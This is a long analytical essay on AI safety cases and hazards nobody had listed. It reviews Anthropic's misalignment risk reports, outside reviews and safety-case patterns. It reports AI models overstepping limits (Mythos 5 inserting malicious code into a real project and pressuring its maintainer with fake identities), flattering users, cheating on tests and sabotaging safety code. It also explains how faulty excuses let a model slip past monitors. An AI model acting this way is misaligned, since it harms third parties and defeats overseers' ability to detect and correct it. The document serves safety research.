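Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general or sabotage particular projects. It could hide weaknesses in code or poison training data to help a future misaligned model. It could escape from the company's computers or run inside them without authorisation. It could also interfere with research at other AI companies or with decisions in major governments.

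The total risk, R, is the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic divides it into three parts, which can be written as

R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered).

The first part is risk through the eight pathways, the second is risk through any other pathway, and the third is risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately created. Anthropic then splits the first part by type of misalignment: known, unknown but pervasive (present across a wide range of situations), and unknown but context-dependent (present only in circumstances that testing might miss). The risk from each type is

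probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Eight claims supply rough values for these terms, in words rather than numbers:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
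4. The expected harm from unknown, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown, pervasive misalignment.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient, so risk outside the eight pathways is low.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

No published pattern has this structure, and it suits the system well. Claims 3 and 4 address defects that nobody has found, which the kettle's safety argument could not do. Claim 1 supports several of the others, because finding no misalignment is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 1 also gives some protection outside the eight pathways, since a model that can't act covertly would have trouble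 sabotaging anything unnoticed.

The argument for Claim 5 is that a model would probably need several attempts to cause serious harm, that many of them would happen where monitors could see them, and that Anthropic would catch at least one and respond. If each attempt has an independent chance d of detection, the chance of catching at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

With invented values of 5% for d and 50 for n, this is about 92%. If the monitors weren't looking for that kind of behaviour and d fell to 0.1%, it would be about 5%. The reasoning therefore works much better for a pathway the monitors have been told to look for.

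Anthropic's monitors do have some general instructions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they look for severe violations of the user's intentions, deliberate sabotage, weakened security, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that contributes to the eight pathways. He would add a category for behaviour the monitor doesn't understand. This seems a good idea, because a hazard nobody has described may look puzzling long before it looks dangerous. But it would also produce many false alarms, and Anthropic's researchers manually review only about 50 records of model activity a week. Mowshowitz also objects that the monitors skip steps in which a model uses no tools, so they might miss a model's planning or its attempts to persuade a user.

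### Is the threat modelling sufficient?

Claim 7 is a completeness claim, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating it openly and arguing for it. The equivalent claim is only an assumption in Hawkins and Kelly's High-Level pattern. But Anthropic gives Claim 7 about two pages, compared with twelve for Claim 3. The argument is mainly that the company has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that it has a good case for each. This describes a conscientious search but doesn't estimate how much it missed.

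Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 with an argument borrowed from machine learning. Developers test a model on "held-out" examples they did not use in training, because good results on the training examples might not carry over. Anthropic thought about these eight pathways while building its defences, so its success against them is weak evidence that it could stop a ninth. The list would be much better evidence if somebody else had written it after the defences were in place.

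Anthropic could run that test by asking outsiders who had not seen the report to write down pathways, then checking how many were new and whether existing safeguards would stop them. If the safeguards stopped nine out of ten new pathways, Claim 7 would still need work, but its support would not depend only on what the report's writers could imagine.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic relies on the claim beyond its own term, using it again in Claim 5 to argue that irreversible harm from inside the company would come mainly through escape or an unauthorised copy. If the list of pathways is incomplete, both parts of the argument are weaker.

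Some definitions exclude other hazards. Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's published principles. This excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work. Mowshowitz relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a careless model could set up other AI agents badly and so cause misaligned behaviour without being misaligned itself. Anthropic could reply that carelessness belongs in a different assessment, but readers would then need to know which one.

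Cyberattacks are also missing from the report's three main threats, although Anthropic does test its models' hacking abilities. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but still finds the omission odd.

Anthropic raised the report's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It later attributed this to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, though it thought the report's eight claims probably still supported "very low". The new evidence had no obvious place in the argument, so Anthropic adjusted the rating by judgement. It was right to put its judgement ahead of the argument's structure, but readers can't trace the rating back through the claims, and being able to do so is supposed to be the advantage of setting out an argument this way.

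Anthropic also partly withdrew an earlier conclusion when new information undermined it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards discovered after the February report, and the August report changed the rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's policy encourages such revisions by requiring each report to review past decisions and changes in safeguards.

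### From one report to the next

An argument that Anthropic kept reusing would in effect be a pattern. So far, Anthropic has changed the argument more than it has changed the list of threats.

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) made three key claims, analysed particular pathways, and found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. In February 2026, Anthropic excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions were central from its report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reused that report's claim headings the same month in its broader risk report, which covered a few "particularly salient catastrophic risks". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, organised the argument differently. By August, the company was using its sum of three terms and eight claims, including one on misalignment that somebody creates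 deliberately.

From February to August, the reports' structure changed but the description of the threat stayed much the same, and Mowshowitz recognised the eight pathways as a list he had seen before. A novel hazard calls for roughly the opposite. The changes in structure may well have improved the reasoning about listed pathways, but they make successive reports harder to compare. Reusing the threat description saves effort and keeps hard-won lessons, but it gives the authors less reason to look for what is missing.

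Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic tightened the report's wording to clarify that some passages concerned only risks from alignment failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. The correction was sensible, since nobody could support the wider claim. It also shows how easily readers can mistake a conclusion about known failures for one about all failures.

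Four reports between February and August 2026 are too few to predict how this practice will develop. A useful pattern for such reports would standardise questions such as who looked for a ninth pathway, how they looked and what they found. It would let authors change both the pathways and the claims.

### Outsiders as a second search

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. This is a known type of hazard arising by a different route, the mildest grade of novelty, but it bears directly on the report's conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

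On that occasion METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers of the August report had less material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say that they used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed the whole of it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused right of veto matters, because readers would not know about a review that the company had blocked.

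Anthropic's policy sets better terms for a full external review. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, must see the report almost without redactions, and may publish anything that isn't confidential. However, the policy requires this review only for reports that cover AI capable of automating research and that leave out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report. The questions for the reviewer include whether the report has enough information to assess "the identified risks" and where the reviewer disagrees, but not which risks the report missed. A good reviewer would probably raise those anyway, and adding the question would be easy.

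As another check, Anthropic shares each full report with at least 200 employees and collects internal feedback on gaps in the analysis. The Nimrod's crews, by contrast, had hardly heard of their aircraft's safety case.

Outsiders can look beyond the document if they have access to the systems it describes. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. According to Mowshowitz, none was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This is mildly reassuring, but it also shows that the company's list of weaknesses was incomplete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

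In October 2026, Anthropic made this kind of access more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

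People with this access could notice things that never reach a risk report, such as an engineer's worry or a strange result that nobody followed up. They can also start before the company has settled on an argument, when it is easier to add a new threat. Anthropic's arrangement looks more promising for unlisted hazards because the access is broad. OpenAI's has the advantage of four organisations with different specialities, provided that the standard categories aren't just divided among them. If each assessor examines a separate area, nobody can compare their lists to estimate what they all missed, and no one may check for hazards that fall between two areas.

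Because METR works with both companies, it can recognise at one a problem it first saw at the other, which should help with known hazards that a list omits. But it also brings the same habits and blind spots to both, including any its staff have picked up from threat lists they have read. The companies could reduce that problem by giving at least one assessor an open brief and showing it their list of threats only after it has written its own.

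## Hazards that surfaced after AI models were tested or released

An outside assessor may notice a threat missing from a company's list before anyone gets hurt. Often, though, users, families, security staff or researchers studying something else have revealed the gap only later. Four cases are documented well enough to compare the hazard with what people were checking for at the time: flattery by OpenAI's GPT-4o, harm to users in mental distress, an AI model's attack on a real software project during a test, and broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

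### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes how users soon complained about the tone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a more worrying example, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which the model provided.

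OpenAI took roughly three days to recognise the hazard, and did so only after the update had reached the public. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the checks it used before releasing a model.

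| Check | What it covered | What happened with this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and well behaved in use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
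| Frontier risk tests and red teaming | Severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, known harms, and possible new ones | OpenAI reserves these for potentially frontier models and risky new products |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

Sycophancy was a known hazard before the update. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues had found it in five AI assistants, and had also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The update therefore belongs in the middle grade of novelty, which covers known hazards that the list omitted.

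The 2023 finding also helps explain the cause. During one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

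The user trial had little chance of exposing the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please people should do well when OpenAI asks them if they like it. A safety argument that cited both the training signal and the trial would have seemed to have two independent sources of support, but both shared the fault of favoring a model that pleases people.

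The testers' unease was better evidence than the numbers, but OpenAI overruled the testers because the numbers looked good, a decision it now calls wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when it can't measure them precisely. This last change is the most useful for novel hazards, since a tester can notice that something is wrong before anyone has a test or a name for it.

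### Users in mental distress

Before April 2025, OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about suicide. It was also studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT but had not yet made that research part of its release checks. In its first explanation of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later added that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

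A single answer may look harmless even when months of similar answers do damage. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A model could therefore pass a test that asked it one question about suicide but respond unsafely to someone who had been talking to it every night for weeks.

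In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 17 months by then. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, and their ratings would barely affect the average. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate gives about 560,000 people.

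Several lawsuits concern the period before these tests. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing to launch GPT-4o sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly urged the boy to seek help. Seven more suits, four of them over suicides, followed in November. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. A suit filed in January 2026 makes similar allegations about the death of a 40-year-old man.

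These allegations don't establish what OpenAI knew. But if the one about internal warnings is correct, some people at the company had already identified the hazard, and a rule about who could stop the launch would have mattered more than a more thorough search for hazards.

The case involves two hazards that differ in how new they were. OpenAI already listed dangerous answers about suicide as a hazard, but long conversations were a new way to elicit them. Emotional dependence was also a known hazard, but the release checks did not cover it. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described how readily people confided in his simple chatbot, ELIZA.

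Developers can catch these problems earlier once they test for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has separate evaluations for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating. Listing suicide and self-harm as a hazard didn't prevent the new model from handling some of these conversations worse than earlier models, but Anthropic found the regression in its own tests. It largely corrected the problem by changing the model's standing instructions in its own chat application, and said it was working on a fix in training.

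### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, AISI ran seven AI models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks that it uses to test models' hacking abilities. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test, and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Human reviewers recognised the code as malicious, and it was never accepted. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

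For a cybersecurity test, UK AISI deliberately gave AI models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

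The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the models as they worked.

Anthropic reported in its June system card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals and, according to an analysis of the model's internal workings, was aware that these actions were transgressive. Attacking strangers to finish a test was therefore a new route to a type of hazard Anthropic had already listed. However, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" at the time, and none of its eight pathways to catastrophe describes an attack on an unrelated software project.

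A few months earlier, Anthropic had made a stronger claim about a predecessor, Mythos Preview. Redwood Research quotes the April risk update, in which Anthropic concluded that this model had no "unknown propensities" that would increase the risk. This implies that Anthropic had identified every propensity of the model that would do so. The July incident doesn't refute the claim, because it involved a different model, but it shows how much would have to be true for such a claim to hold.

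The other list is AISI's own assessment of what could go wrong during its test. The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had not anticipated that a model would use the connection to target real people. In its published alignment tests of earlier models, AISI had checked whether the models would sabotage safety research, and it had warned that it could test only a limited number of scenarios.

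Three days before the behaviour began, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had caught all five models in another study cheating on cyber tasks. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but it was a hint, because in both cases a model breaks the rules to finish a task.

Similar incidents had occurred elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records of model activity. The scan missed some records, and Anthropic discovered the fourth case in August, about seven months after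 it happened.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found the same four cases again, but no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show how good the search was. A search that detected 80% of such cases would find all four 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. Its designers also already knew what these four cases looked like.

### What the replays revealed

AISI's researchers later recreated the attack with simulated tools, so no model could reach the real internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received when it resumed the task, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

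After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the edits were combined with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A developer therefore can't rely on a model's answers to questions about right and wrong to predict how it will behave during a long task. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and the reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues judged clearly invalid always favoured continuing. They suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks causes this, but say their evidence is indirect.

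Such excuses can mislead monitors too. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A safety argument that depends on catching at least one of many attempts is much weaker if the same excuse gets every attempt past the monitor.

The researchers also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 8%. The result for Opus 4.8 suggests that someone could have found the hazard before Mythos 5 existed. But the researchers wrote these scenarios after the incident, when they already knew what to look for.

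The newer Anthropic models did much better, with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Both explanations may be partly right, and until someone can separate them, the low rates are weak evidence that Anthropic has fixed the problem.

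AISI now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. Both measures should also reduce harm from other unexpected behaviour. AISI also checks that models can solve each task in the intended way, because errors in some of the July instructions had made that impossible. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows that AISI had added the hazard to its tests of unreleased models by the end of September. That test is difficult to interpret, however, because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated.

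### Bad examples with broad effects

Researchers found the fourth hazard before it was known to have hurt anyone. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none.

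The team also trained a model on the same kind of code, but in these examples the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not misbehave more broadly, so the code alone was evidently not the cause, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

Of the four, this comes closest to a hazard nobody had described before. The model trained on insecure code still usually refused harmful requests, so a test for weakened refusals would probably have missed the change. An engineer could still call it a new way to cause an old problem, because researchers had known since at least 2023 that further training could weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI had promised to search for "unknown unknowns", but outside researchers found this effect while studying a different question, about six months after OpenAI began letting customers train GPT-4o on their own examples.

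Later work confirmed the effect and suggested remedies. Turner and colleagues produced it in much smaller models by training them on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. OpenAI researchers largely reversed it by training the model on a few hundred good examples. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a version that began with cheating on programming tasks. This is a more realistic concern because models sometimes learn to cheat during ordinary training. In one test, their model tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. They reduced the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, so that it did not associate cheating with being malicious.

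### Would a safety argument have caught them?

Like the accident inquiries, these four cases can't show how often hazard lists fail, because they include only hazards that became public. Any judgement about them also involves hindsight. The likely contribution of each kind of argument is as follows.

| Hazard | Pattern with one branch per hazard | Bespoke argument |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Had room for it, but would not have prompted a search | Might have prompted one by examining the new reward signal |
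| Harm to users in distress | Would have had a branch for suicide, which could have hidden the gap | Might have prompted a search by examining how people used ChatGPT |
| Attack on a software project | Could have recorded it as a reckless action | Anthropic's did not describe it; one about AISI's test setup might have |
| Misbehaviour after narrow training | Would have recorded it afterwards | Would probably have recorded it afterwards |

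A pattern with a branch for {Hazard X} can include all four hazards once somebody has named them. Such a branch could even do harm. In the mental health case, an engineer could have filled it in with "dangerous answers about suicide", cited good results from short tests, and considered the subject covered.

A bespoke argument has a better chance than a fixed pattern of revealing a hazard that comes from something specific to the system. Someone explaining why the GPT-4o update was safe would have had to describe the new reward signal, and a reader who knew the research on sycophancy could have objected. But a pattern with a branch on interactions, like Kelly and McDermid's, could have prompted the same discussion.

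The Mythos 5 case is the most direct evidence about bespoke arguments, because Anthropic already had one in place. The company knew its model well and had noticed reckless behaviour, but its assessment of catastrophic risk followed a list of pathways that did not cover this hazard. For AISI, a short argument about the test would probably have been more useful. Its author would have had to explain what the model could reach through the internet and why that was acceptable for a model this capable. AISI could have put those questions in a pattern and answered them again for every new model.

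Neither kind of argument would have led anyone to expect that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile to humans. A rule adapted from the Hazardous Contribution pattern, to search for hazards again after every stage of training, might still have exposed the problem. If 20% of answers were misaligned, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent attempts would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The rate would be lower on questions that nobody had chosen to elicit misalignment, but testers could still have noticed the problem without collecting many answers. However, they would have needed a reason to ask a model trained to write code about other subjects.

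## Patterns designed for hazards discovered late

Some newer argument patterns make the continuing search for hazards part of the safety argument, as Feakins and colleagues and others have urged. Engineers in older industries often wrote a bespoke safety case for each project, relying on expert judgement and repeated review. Lee and colleagues support putting the search into a pattern because they think the bespoke approach can't keep up with AI, where models change too quickly and many of the teams that deploy them have never written a safety case.

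They also found little earlier work to build on. At most 10% of the 112 studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring during use and to decisions about how to act on the results.

### The discovery-driven pattern

Lee and colleagues offer four patterns, including discovery-driven evaluation, which is designed for hazards that nobody can list beforehand. They consider a full list of hazards infeasible for AI, so whoever writes the safety case has to justify safety knowing the list is incomplete.

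The pattern allows three types of claim. A contextual claim is that the system is safe in a limited setting, such as with one group of users or on one kind of task. A capability-limited claim is that the system can't or won't do something, such as comply with a harmful request. A marginal claim is that the system is at least as safe as some other system or process. Each is narrower than "the model is safe", so there are fewer hazards to miss.

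In their example, the top claim is that an AI system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. Four things support it:

1. The developer restricts access, isolates the system and limits how fast anyone can use it.
2. The developer has identified a risk, such as prompt leakage (the system reveals its hidden instructions), has explained how it happens, and has added a filter to prevent it.
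3. Tests after the fix show, with a stated level of statistical confidence, that the risk is below a threshold.
4. The developer documents a continuing search for new risks and links the results to monitoring.

Steps 2 and 3 still depend on somebody having identified the risk. If the developer runs 3,000 independent test conversations after adding the filter and sees no leaks, it can be 95% confident that the leakage rate in similar conversations is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That result doesn't show whether the system gives dangerous advice. Step 1 works like the circuit breaker and is more useful against unlisted hazards.

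Step 4, the only part that deals with the search itself, is the least developed. Lee and colleagues treat the search as evidence and give it no claim of its own, so a developer doesn't have to argue that the search is good enough or say what result would defeat the top claim. A developer that repeated the same ten tests every month could document them faithfully and appear to follow the pattern. Lee and colleagues do ask for evidence that is recent, reproducible and complete in its coverage, so a careful reviewer would have grounds to object. The pattern would be better if it included a goal that the search is likely to find serious hazards before they do intolerable harm, and required an argument for it.

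Explaining a new hazard is also harder than step 2 suggests. Lee and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a program that kept crashing. Its engineers considered memory leaks, corrupted data and overheating, and settled on memory leaks when fixing them stopped the crashes. Lee and colleagues warn that such reasoning is prone to confirmation bias unless somebody cross-checks it. A developer with the wrong explanation may write a filter that blocks the reported example but leaves the cause in place.

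### Updates, and a case study of something else

The continuous-evolution pattern is for systems whose model, data or tools keep changing. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this claim by showing that the update followed a change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that live measurements stay within preset limits.

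This usefully makes the developer reopen the safety case at every update. But the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would probably have passed, since OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. A finding of "no significant difference" can also mean that the test was too small to detect one.

Lee and colleagues applied one of their patterns to a government tool for evaluating tenders. Two people normally score each bid, but in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. Bids have no known correct score, so the team used their marginal-risk pattern, which requires only that the new process be no worse than the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The researchers concluded that the government could safely adopt the tool.

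The difference is less than half a tender in 200. Consistency is also a limited measure of quality, since a person and a model might agree on a score only because both are too generous to well-written bids. More importantly, the case study did not use the discovery-driven pattern, so it provides no evidence that the pattern helps anyone discover a hazard.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at York designed the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) to connect safety arguments that people usually write separately. It has modules for the ethics of using an AI system, the safety of the whole system, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models.

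The system module is the most useful for new hazardous behaviour. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside its defined operating context, so engineers have to consider conditions they did not design for. Below this claim, they argue about the hazardous scenarios they have identified, and a marker on the diagram points to a separate argument about how they generated, reviewed and updated those scenarios. Hawkins, a co-author, made completeness an assumption in the High-Level pattern, but in this module engineers have to argue for it.

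Habli and colleagues also show that a hazard can lead to changes in the system as well as the diagram. A model that recommended treatment for sepsis had learned to make sudden large changes to the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. It did this in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers changed the training to penalize such jumps, and the model's rate fell to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. Retraining is also much easier for a small medical model than for a frontier model with millions of users.

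The general-purpose module is weaker. Habli and colleagues adapted it from the four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues proposed. For each capability, the developer argues either that it can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. A capability that nobody has noticed has no branch in the argument, and the module has no equivalent of the argument about how engineers found the scenarios, although one would be easy to add.

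Habli and colleagues recommend that developers make sure the model shows no behaviour such as hiding abilities during tests, and assess the safety risk once they know where people will use the model. They want monitoring and regular updates to keep the argument valid, but their paper focuses on the argument's structure. They illustrate the modules with different systems, including a dressing robot and a satellite that detects wildfires, and say the field urgently needs more case studies.

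### From losses to claims

STPA can give a developer a more systematic way to fill in an argument. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an existing sketch in which an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders. Mylius also explains how the results of such an analysis become a safety case in CAE. The levels, from the top down, are:

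- Top claim: The system is safe to deploy in a stated context.
- Losses: The company prevents each outcome it can't accept, such as the theft of its code.
- Hazards: It prevents the conditions that could lead to each loss, such as the agent sending sensitive data outside.
- Control actions: Certain actions prevent each hazard. For example, the safety team can shut the agent down.
- Unsafe control actions: Each action could fail because nobody takes it, or because somebody takes it wrongly, at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time. The team might shut the agent down too late.
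- Loss scenarios: There are reasons why that could happen. Managers might want to finish an urgent project, and security staff might lack the authority to overrule them.
- Evidence: Specific measures deal with each scenario.

Mylius found several causes that the original sketch had not made explicit. Besides the delayed shutdown, the agent might persuade the person checking its work to approve something harmful, or a memory reset might fail unnoticed. Some of these causes are human or organisational, and the Finnish study of process plants suggested that older methods are especially poor at finding such causes.

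The comparison is not a strict test, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius analysed an imaginary deployment, and grants that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Experiments have not shown that STPA is more reliable than other methods. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. According to Google, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement in hindsight and about a different kind of system.

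STPA helps most with new routes to a known hazard. Mylius assumed that an earlier exercise had produced the list of 18 hazards, and analyzed only one of them. The six losses in the example all belong to the AI company: intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project would count only as damage to the company's reputation or legal position. Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses, such as harm to national security. That would help a great deal, because a list of unacceptable losses is shorter and changes less than a list of the ways they could happen.

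*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the same approach to look for ways people could lose control of AI systems. In one scenario, an agent that is supposed to flag certain conversations flags them as expected but is really deciding for itself which actions serve its own goals, and monitoring that only checked the flags would not detect this.

When an incident disproves an assumption, the links between these levels show which claims need revision. These links may be more useful than the original search, at least for hazards that no search would have found.

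### Arguments built from doubts

Other researchers start from the reasons why an argument might be wrong. In eliminative argumentation, authors gain confidence in a claim by listing defeaters and eliminating them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. For the claim that a kettle is unlikely to catch fire when it boils dry, they could be:

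- Rebutting, which gives a reason to think the claim is false: a customer's kettle has caught fire.
- Undermining, which casts doubt on the evidence: the laboratory only tested new kettles.
- Undercutting, which attacks the reasoning: a cut-off that works in the laboratory won't prevent a fire if the owner has taped down the switch.

A developer can't establish confidence in an assurance case just by counting the doubts it has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that gives the number of resolved defeaters (doubts about the argument) out of the total, without defining how much confidence each one adds. A developer with 9 out of 10 resolved could reach 19 out of 20 by adding ten trivial doubts and answering them. Finding a serious new doubt lowers the score, which gives developers a reason not to look for one.

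*Assurance 2.0* has authors examine the case for a claim, the case against it, and the doubts that remain. They can still reuse parts of an argument through "theories", which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes as templates for smaller arguments within a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) expects the structure to gain new claims and evidence as engineers deal with defeaters. A developer can therefore start from a pattern without being limited to its original branches.

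*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt. One of its example cards concerns a drone that flies out of its operator's sight. The safety case includes the claim that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft and other hazards. This claim relies on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but analysis after test flights showed that glare and partial cloud could make the sensors give conflicting readings. The drone then alternated between avoiding an object and ignoring it.

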